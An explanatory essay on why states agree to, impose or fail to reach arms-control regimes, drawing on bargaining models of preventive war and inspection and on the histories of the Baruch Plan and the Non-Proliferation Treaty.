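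The follower has some room to bargain, because its membership raises the leaders' benefit from 3 to 4. But even if the leaders gave it all of that gain, the follower would only get back to where it started. A government in this position might win several changes to a treaty and still be worse off than it was at the start. To judge whether such a regime was imposed, one has to compare membership both with staying out and with the situation before the leaders acted.

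One of Gruber's cases is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement, which followed an earlier deal between the United States and Canada that threatened to draw trade and investment away from Mexico. The argument is hard to prove in a particular case, because a government can have several reasons for joining and may not reveal whether it preferred the old situation. Rosecrance's review of the book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions that the balance of power should make them oppose, but disagreed with his explanation of why institutions had grown stronger and more numerous.

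Members who lose out under a regime are unlikely to defend it. Puchala and Hopkins (1982), in *International Regimes*, argue that these members comply because refusing would leave them worse off, while developing rival norms that matter little until power shifts. Their example of a strongly biased regime is European colonialism between 1870 and 1914, when the imperial powers met at conferences to limit each other's expansion and compensate any power that lost out, but ruled their colonies without such consideration. Puchala and Hopkins expect regimes to last longer if they are fairer or compensate the losers, though they concede that many exploitative regimes have lasted a long time.

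### When a leader attacks to stop a rival arming

Gruber's leaders can tolerate a follower that stays out, but a state may be less willing to tolerate a rival that is building a powerful weapon. It may launch a *preventive attack* to stop the rival from gaining that capability.

War is puzzling because it destroys things the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger would win a war 80 percent of the time, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state expects 70 from a war and the weaker expects 10, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90.

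States may miss such a settlement because they hide how strong they are. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had far better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

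Fearon's other explanation is that states may know everything about each other and still be unable to commit to a deal, because nobody above them can enforce it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks scholars had relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. He points out that war became more likely in the late 1930s as Britain learned more about Hitler, because Britain became more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Powell argues that the inability to commit leads to war when a large, rapid shift in the balance of power is about to happen.

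A leader might expect to get 80 of the 100 units of value it will share with a rival in future, but only 50 if the rival gets a new weapon. The rival can promise never to use the weapon to demand more, but once it is armed, nothing will force it to keep that promise. If the leader can reliably prevent the weapon with a strike and would lose 20 units by striking, it ends up with 60, which is better than 50. If it would lose 40, it ends up with only 40 and does better to let the rival arm.

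More generally, attacking is better than doing nothing if

q × L > C

where L is the loss the leader expects if the rival arms (here 30), q is the chance that the attack prevents that loss, and C is the cost of attacking. A strike that costs 20 is worthwhile only if it has better than a two-in-three chance of success. If it would merely delay the weapon, it saves less than the full 30 and has to be cheaper.

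The rival could try to prevent a strike by making concessions to the leader. When a reliable strike costs 20, the concessions must be worth at least 10, the difference between the 60 the leader gets by attacking and the 50 it gets by waiting. Whether the rival can offer that much depends on the speed of the shift in power as well as its size. A rival that needs many years to build the weapon can make the concessions while it is still weak, but one that will be armed within months has little time to do so, and the leader cannot trust it to make them later.

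A leader could also stay ahead by building more weapons. Powell observes that this gives it another reason to fight, because deterring a rival forever may cost more than trying once to remove the threat. If staying ahead costs 2 a year, after ten years the leader will have spent as much as the strike would have cost.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more important in practice than the fear of being attacked first. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, a list of wars leaves out the times a leader watched a rival grow and did not attack, so it cannot show how often a shift in power leads to an attack.

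Debs and Monteiro (2014) add in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that the rising state chooses to make. If the leader can see such an investment perfectly, peace prevails, because a rival that knows arming will bring an attack does not arm. The leader has then imposed restraint without fighting.

If the rival can arm in secret, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone notices, and the leader may attack without conclusive evidence. If the leader would lose 30 from the rival's arming and 20 from a strike that reliably prevents it, attacking is worthwhile when the leader thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the rival is arming. If the leader would lose only 6 from the strike, a likelihood of just over 20 percent is enough. A leader that loses less by attacking is therefore more likely to attack a state that is not arming.

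### Why inspection can prevent a deal

States seldom agree to limit their arms, even though inspections could reduce the danger of secrecy and military spending took about 2.2 percent of the world's output in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to two requirements that can conflict. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

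They put the first requirement into a formula. In a simplified form that ignores the lower value of future benefits, a state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is what the state loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, which applies even if the arming succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known and the deal ends. The right side is the expected gain.

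Suppose a deal is worth 20 to a state, and a year of secret arming costs 2 and has a 20 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 70. The expected gain from arming is 14 − 2 = 12. If monitoring catches half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, the chance that the deal ends is 20 percent plus half of the remaining 80 percent, or 60 percent. The expected penalty is then 60 percent of 20, or 12, which is just enough to deter cheating.

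Suppose a deal requires each state to be able to catch at least 50 percent of the other's attempts to cheat. If spies and satellites can catch that many, the states can have what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. If spies and satellites catch only 20 percent, the states need an open deal, in which inspectors raise the figure to 50 percent. But inspectors may also learn enough to make attacking attractive to their own state. If that happens once inspection is good enough to catch 70 percent of attempts, any level from 50 to 70 percent would support a deal. If it happens at 40 percent, no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough for the inspected state.

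Fearon's account of surprise attacks shows how information can make a settlement impossible. Suppose two states are dividing 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and whichever attacks first wins 55 percent of the time. Each expects 45 from attacking first, so both prefer an even split. If each then learns so much about the other's defences that the first attacker wins 80 percent of the time, each expects 70 from attacking first, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often been so extreme, even in July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible settlements than eliminates it.

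Coe and Vaynman find that when inspection reveals nothing militarily useful, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With thorough enough inspection, the monitoring state would see any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. Both sides would also save the cost of arming.

How severe the conflict is depends on what the states want to limit and where it is kept. A ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons requires inspecting a fairly small number of large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs is much harder to check, because the work is small in scale, resembles ordinary explosives testing, and could take place on many military bases. For technologies that also have civilian uses, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further dilemma, in which states want to limit the military competition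 without giving up the civilian benefits.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work. That office also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

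Iraq's case shows how a state that isn't arming can have good reason to act as if it were. Coe and Vaynman believe that there would have been no war if inspection had been safe for Saddam, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because the United States also wanted to remove him and Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Their other cases involve states that were more evenly matched. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They made no such deal on aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

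In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The treaty that followed allowed less intrusive inspections, including the use of a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

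The missile treaty fits the theory less well than the warships do. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals were resisting inspection to hide waste and incompetence, so the danger they perceived fell partly because they had changed their minds. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

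Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the obstacle important, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending the obstacle caused. They suggest that better sensors would help, since states could check more from outside, and that open societies should find it easier to make deals with each other. An independent inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and the spying in Iraq shows how a state can lose that trust.

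### When to expect agreement, imposition or neither

Many cases fall between free agreement and imposition. In the earlier example, the leader has 80 now and will have 50 if its rival arms. If the leader can safely check whether the rival is arming, and an attack would certainly work, it will accept a deal that leaves it at least as well off as the better of its two alternatives, attacking or letting the rival arm. The cost of attacking therefore limits how much the rival can get in return for staying unarmed.

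| Cost of attacking | Leader's best result without a deal | Most the rival can get by a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75, by attacking | 25 |
| 20 | 60, by attacking | 40 |
| 40 | 50, by letting the rival arm | 50 |

When attacking costs 5, the rival can get at most 25, slightly more than the 20 it already has. It may get less if the leader can present its terms as final. This is close to pure imposition, even if both governments sign a treaty. As the cost of attacking rises, the rival can demand more. Once that cost exceeds 30, the threat to attack is no longer credible, and the two can agree only because a deal saves them the cost of arming.

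These models therefore predict agreement when force would cause greater losses than it prevents, each side has something to gain from restraint, and each can check on the other without endangering it. The last condition matters much less for coordination rules, because a party that breaks them mostly harms itself.

Imposition is likely when the leading state can monitor those who refuse and can attack or punish them with little loss to itself. It can also happen without threats, when a group of leading states gains by going ahead alone and leaves those outside the group worse off. In both cases, the weaker states may consent, and the leaders may offer them something to encourage this.

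The remaining possibility is that no rules emerge. If attacking would bring unacceptable losses and inspection is too dangerous, both sides go on arming. If attacking would bring few losses but the leading state cannot see what its rival is doing, it may go to war on suspicion. And where a strong state can already do as it likes, as with satellite photography, it may see no need for rules.

Governments must make these calculations before the rival's weapon exists, when they can only guess how much they would lose if the rival got it and whether an attack would prevent that. A leading state that decides against attacking may have judged the losses from an attack too great, or it may have greatly overestimated how long the rival would need to build the weapon.

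## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It proposed a treaty to put atomic energy under international ownership while trying to keep uranium and nuclear knowledge away from other countries. Several prominent people also wanted it to threaten or attack the Soviet Union. Neither a treaty nor imposed control followed, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

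Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about later technologies. They caution that it is a single case, that one large shock might have changed its outcome, and that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

### From Stimson's bargain to a United Nations commission

In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, advised President Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union no atomic information without a real concession in return, such as freer government at home. By September 1945 he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he conceded that the bomb could not serve "as a direct lever" to change Russia, and that demanding internal reforms would make them less likely by causing resentment.

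Stimson now wanted a covenant with Britain and the Soviet Union under which the Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea poorly thought out because it included no safeguards or punishments. Some who heard Stimson present it thought he was proposing to give the Soviets the bomb.

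In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, proposed that countries first open their basic research to each other's scientists and then accept United Nations inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. That month Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared their support for international control, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were doubtful but not opposed. According to papers published by the US State Department, in early 1946 they could not yet see a realistic system of inspection, but thought the search for one had to continue because the alternative was an arms race.

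### Who would own the uranium and the plants

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chose five consultants to work out an American plan. They were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the bomb project; David Lilienthal, who headed a large public power agency; and three company executives. After seven weeks they had agreed on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

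The consultants did not think inspectors could police atomic industries that governments ran for themselves. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would also run all the dangerous plants, and license and inspect the safer work left to individual countries.

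This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Since only the Authority could lawfully run a uranium mine, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, it would alarm other governments, which would also have plants they could seize.

The consultants relied heavily on the hope that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that made it useless for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill could undo this. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and it has not proved workable since.

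Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added swift punishment for violators and ruled out any veto to protect them.

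Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he wanted a treaty outlawing the production and use of atomic weapons. Members would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws against violations.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
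|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium and plants** | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and runs dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants and oversees mining, much of it private | Each country keeps its own |
| **Inspection** | The Authority inspects what countries keep | The same, beginning with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium | No inspectorate, only a committee on preventing harmful uses |
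| **Security Council veto** | No change | No veto on punishing violators | Veto kept |
| **American bombs** | Given up at a stage left to negotiation | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch put most of his effort into a clause to stop any of the five great powers on the Security Council from vetoing a punishment. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. But the veto probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could still act against it, even declare war, whatever the Security Council did. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic" straight after the speech. Baruch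 had little room to drop the clause because he had told the American public that it was vital.

### Why the order of steps mattered most

The consultants had avoided the question of when the United States would give up its bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains in its chapter on the transition that the schedule would not affect whether the system worked once it was running, but might decide whether countries accepted it. The consultants therefore left most of the schedule to the negotiators. They fixed only the first step, requiring the Authority to find and control the world's raw materials before doing anything else.

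That start suited the United States. Its bombs, plants and skilled workers would stay where they were in the early years, so the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. In the letter it sent with the report, Acheson's committee added that nothing in the plan required the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. The committee saw some risk in sharing scientific information at the outset. It estimated that the information might save up to one year for a country able to build a bomb in five, but it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one in that time.

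Baruch kept this order and made it stricter. The survey of uranium and thorium would come early, and the United States would stop making bombs only when "an adequate system for control" was in operation. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both, after which the United States would decide whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

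If the talks had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have learned where the Soviet Union's atomic mines and plants were. American planners badly lacked that information and could hardly choose targets for an air attack without it. The Soviet Union could not have taken the information back. This is an acute case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspection exposes the inspected state.

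Gromyko's proposed sequence put the risk on the United States. If his treaty had collapsed after three months, the United States would have lost its bombs while the Soviet Union still had its large army in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, attributes the American refusal to the rapid shrinking of the country's conventional forces and the government's unwillingness to surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

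Each plan was therefore safe for the country that proposed it and dangerous for the other at nearly every stage before the last. Nobody could enforce the later steps, so whichever side conceded first would have had to trust the other to follow. Splitting the exchange into small, simultaneous steps would also have been difficult, because the two sides were giving up different kinds of things. The United States could destroy bombs a few at a time and rebuild them later, but the Soviet Union could not make a mine secret again after an inspector had seen it.

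A few American officials considered going first in a limited way. In a November 1945 memorandum, Groves and Bush described a voluntary step that would leave American material unusable in bombs without a period of preparation, and thought it might have a good effect on the world if taken soon. In October 1946, Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser, studied an immediate halt to bomb production on behalf of Baruch's delegation. Nuclear Secrecy's *Weekly Document 14* (2012) reports that he worried that announcing a halt and later resuming production would seriously harm international relations. The United States took neither step, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded.

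The Soviet side gave some ground on inspection. In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's files to trace what followed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later.

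The dispute over order continued. At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko was still asking for an early convention to ban the weapons, while the report put the ban inside a single treaty covering everything. Two years later, Soviet delegates had instructions that production quotas were useless without a ban. United Nations records of a later debate include a complaint that the Soviet representative had again quoted Acheson's letter of March 1946 out of context.

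Stalin gave way on inspection in principle but not on the order of steps, which is reasonably good evidence that the order was the bigger obstacle. It is weaker evidence about inspection in practice. Approving a sentence about inspection bodies had no practical consequences for Stalin until foreigners asked to enter a Soviet plant, and historians report that he opposed having foreign missions in the country.

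### Uranium and secrecy as means of control

American officials discussed giving an international body control of the world's uranium while trying to get that control for themselves. Groves worked through the Combined Development Trust, a joint venture with Britain to buy up ore. In September 1944 he predicted that the trust could control 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium by the end of the war. In December 1945 he put its share at 97 percent of world uranium output and 65 percent of the thorium supply.

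On the dominant side, the United States and Britain had to bargain with each other to do this. The US State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists separate British and American memoranda, one of them on allocation, prepared before a joint committee met in April 1946.

The Trust failed to deny the Soviet Union uranium because it controlled only the known supply of rich ore, and a determined state could find more. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, and that using it quickly would take a revolution in extraction techniques. He underestimated both its deposits and its ability to get better ore. Cornering the market may have delayed the Soviet bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe do not estimate by how long.

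The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the American programme under a new civilian commission and created a special class of secret information, called restricted data, which covered the design of weapons and the production of their materials. It also barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, which was the same order of steps Baruch had proposed.

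The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with allies as well as rivals. Britain had given its expertise to the American bomb project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to go on cooperating. Truman had not known about their agreement, and he ignored it once he found out. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

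Much of the information the law protected had already got out. In August 1945 the government had published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the money he had spent and partly to mark the limit of what scientists could discuss. He thought the Soviets would learn little from it. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet readers compared two editions and noticed that Groves had removed a passage about an unexpected problem in the reactors at Hanford. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, was passing information to the Soviets from inside the project.

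Secrecy also damaged American judgement. Groves's confidence that the Soviets were far behind seems to have rested largely on the uranium purchases. Because the purchases were secret, he could tell his critics that they did not know the facts, and they could not check his reasoning.

### Proposals to threaten or attack

Groves thought American superiority was good in itself. He wrote in his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the country would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it kept its lead. In January 1946, as Zaidi and Dafoe quote him, he gave Congress a choice between a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" to outlaw atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy in the field" for the United States and its dependable allies. If such weapons were to exist, he said, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most".

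This is a call for dominance, but not for an attack. Groves also did not expect the agreement to be easy to enforce. Time's *The Atomic Age* reports that he told senators inspectors would need to go "into every man's house", and that the country should keep making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until there was a workable policy.

The air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, as did the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. If the threat had worked, the result would have looked like a negotiated order, with a treaty and an international authority, but the Soviet Union would have joined to avoid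 atomic attack.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist with socialist sympathies, is the most surprising name on the list. He called for the United States to threaten war, which the scholar David Blitz describes as "part of a plan he had developed to promote global peace". Blitz also quotes an audience member who remembered a much harsher speech. In this account, Russell argued that war between the superpowers was inevitable once both had the bomb, and would be far worse than either world war. The only remedy he saw was an American nuclear strike while the Soviets still lacked the bomb, because "after that it would be too late".

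Those are the listener's words rather than Russell's, and the exact wording matters because someone can favour threatening war without favouring an attack, in the belief that the other side will give in. The recollection supports the claim that Russell argued for attacking at least once, but it is much weaker evidence than a text of the speech would be.

### What held the United States back

The American nuclear arsenal was tiny. The country had around seven bombs in early 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered, and American planners did not know where most of them were.

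A limited American strike would probably have led to a general war. The Soviet Union had cut its army from 500 divisions to 175, but the remaining divisions had more firepower than before, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of continental Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe, who admit that their figures are crude, expect that Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops. The allies had more to lose than the United States, and the American government could not easily count on their support. It had already offended Britain and France in late 1945 merely by negotiating with Moscow directly.

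American voters wanted their soldiers home. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack went against American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid would contain the Soviet Union without war. Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

Finally, most officials thought they had plenty of time. From November 1945, Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a system to detect Soviet tests. Yet Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The cost of a bomb project should not have reassured officials either.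 Zaidi and Dafoe report Carl Shulman's calculation that Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the American project, so a similar effort would have taken about 7 percent of that year's output.

All of these considerations weighed against a preventive attack, so it is hard to say which was decisive. But the small arsenal cannot have restrained Truman before 1947, because he did not know about it. He was visibly shocked that year when Lilienthal told him how few bombs there were. In January 1946 a group of war planners had assumed there were 196. Public weariness, the expected toll of a general war and the belief in a long monopoly are better explanations for those years.

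The mistaken estimates also help explain why there was no treaty. A government that thinks its rival is twenty years from building the bomb has little reason either to start a terrible war over it or to give up its own. An accurate forecast would have made both courses more attractive, but nobody can tell from this case which one the United States would have chosen.

### Whether a deal was possible

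Zaidi and Dafoe find that sincerity varied widely on the American side. The consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work. Truman was interested at first but gave up by mid-1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch and his team were weakly committed at best. They preferred no deal to one with further concessions, and expected that without a deal the United States would stay ahead for decades. The historian Shane Maddock mentions the harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda.

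Historians are also critical of the Gromyko Plan. They think Moscow did not expect anyone to accept it and proposed it to embarrass the United States and perhaps to learn about the American programme. Holloway is more cautious about the motive. He reads the cables as evidence that Stalin and Molotov prepared their position carefully, but not that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

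Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail, and they do not think better policymaking would have saved them. Success, in their view, would have required something like a Soviet Union content with junior status, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who feared an arms race much more than the actual ones did. The historian Vladislav Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

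James Chace disagreed, arguing in a 1996 essay, reposted in Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if the United States had followed the cooperative approach that Stimson and Acheson began after Hiroshima. On this view, agreement failed because of the turn towards confrontation, not because of the nature of the weapon.

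The strongest evidence against Chace is timing. In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, before Stimson wrote his September memorandum and ten months before Baruch spoke. So Baruch's manner and his clause about the veto cannot explain why the Soviet Union wanted the bomb. But a state that hopes for a deal may still start a programme, in case the deal fails or to have something to trade.

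Gromyko's recollection forty years later also does not settle whether Stalin would have refused any terms. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin may equally well have refused because he expected the Americans to refuse. Only a serious offer by the United States to give up its atomic weapons first could have shown which was true.

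Zaidi and Dafoe also think a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been equal in nuclear and conventional arms, since each could then have given up the same things at the same time. In one sense they were already nearly equal, because the United States could not have forced the Soviet Union to comply without sacrifices it was unwilling to make. But the American advantage was in bombs and the Soviet advantage was in its army, which made a fair exchange hard to design. The two countries were still unequal after the Soviet test of August 1949. The United States had more than 100 bombs by then, and it responded to the test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952.

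## How two rival powers spread the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In July 1890, seventeen governments, most of them European, signed the Brussels Act. Its main purpose was to end the African slave trade, but it also restricted firearms. Between the Sahara and the Limpopo River, the signatories agreed to allow modern rifles and ammunition only for their own forces and a few licensed individuals. Most Africans there could legally buy nothing better than old flintlocks. The colonial powers had negotiated this rule with each other and imposed it on almost everyone it disarmed. Despite the rule, Ethiopia went on buying modern rifles, many of them through the French port of Djibouti, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

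The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also began as an agreement between rivals about which weapons other countries could have. It is harder to classify as agreed or imposed than the Brussels Act, because the other countries helped write it and most of them wanted it.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members give up the right to build or acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate towards disarmament. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty did not require anyone to hand over existing bombs, so Washington and Moscow no longer had to settle who would disarm first.

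### Why Washington and Moscow wanted the same treaty

In February 1963 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Ireland had been promoting a treaty at the United Nations since 1959, but the superpowers could not agree on what to do about West Germany.

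*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces how the United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO. To keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, the United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO allies would own and crew together. Soviet officials saw the fleet as the first step towards a German bomb. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, predicted that West Germany would get the allies to decide by majority vote, ending the American veto over using the weapons.

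The two governments exchanged drafts in 1965. The American draft banned putting nuclear weapons under the "national control" of another country, which would still have allowed a jointly owned fleet. The Soviet draft denied other countries any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it would also have ended an existing NATO arrangement in which the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe and trained allied forces to deliver them in a war. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought Moscow might give up this wording if Washington gave up the fleet.

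That is roughly what happened. President Johnson had already lost interest in the fleet, and in September 1966 negotiators from both sides spent a week in a New York hotel agreeing on wording. The Soviet Union tolerated NATO's existing arrangement and got an assurance that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. West Germany got a seat on a new NATO committee for nuclear planning. Alberque worked for NATO and was answering a Russian accusation that the arrangement broke the treaty, so he was not neutral. But the drafts he cites show that both governments knew what they were trading.

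*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains why this cooperation came so late. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have the bomb. Then France and China got it and became much harder to manage. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting cooperation collusion because the superpowers arranged it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of some other states.

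The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that France and China were the main cause. In his contribution to Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that both superpowers had to stabilise Europe once the Soviet Union could strike the United States, and that Moscow cared mostly about Germany. He quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. American officials at the time thought Moscow had started with this narrow concern but later wanted a treaty for wider reasons, partly because of China's nuclear tests. Concern about Germany seems to explain the Soviet position better than trouble with allies does, though both gave the superpowers a reason to work together.

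The treaty also didn't require the superpowers to open their military sites to each other, which is what makes inspection dangerous between rivals. When the Americans raised verification in 1965, the Soviets answered that each side's intelligence agencies could handle it. Under the final text, inspectors check only the countries without nuclear weapons.

### What the other countries won

The superpowers controlled much of the negotiation. According to a State Department history, they agreed between themselves in 1961 to set up its main forum, the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and they chaired it together. But they could not dictate the text. In November 1965 they submitted competing resolutions to a committee of the UN General Assembly, which set both aside and adopted one by eight non-aligned countries. That resolution called for a treaty without loopholes that would let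 nuclear or non-nuclear countries spread nuclear weapons.

*The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, 2008) documents how the draft changed after the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts in August 1967. Those texts had no separate article on disarmament and left the inspection article blank. Mexico was the first government to suggest an article committing the nuclear powers to disarmament talks, which became Article VI. The United States had wanted the treaty to last forever but accepted a 25-year limit after Italy, West Germany and others insisted on one. Members would also hold conferences, normally every five years, to review how the treaty was working.

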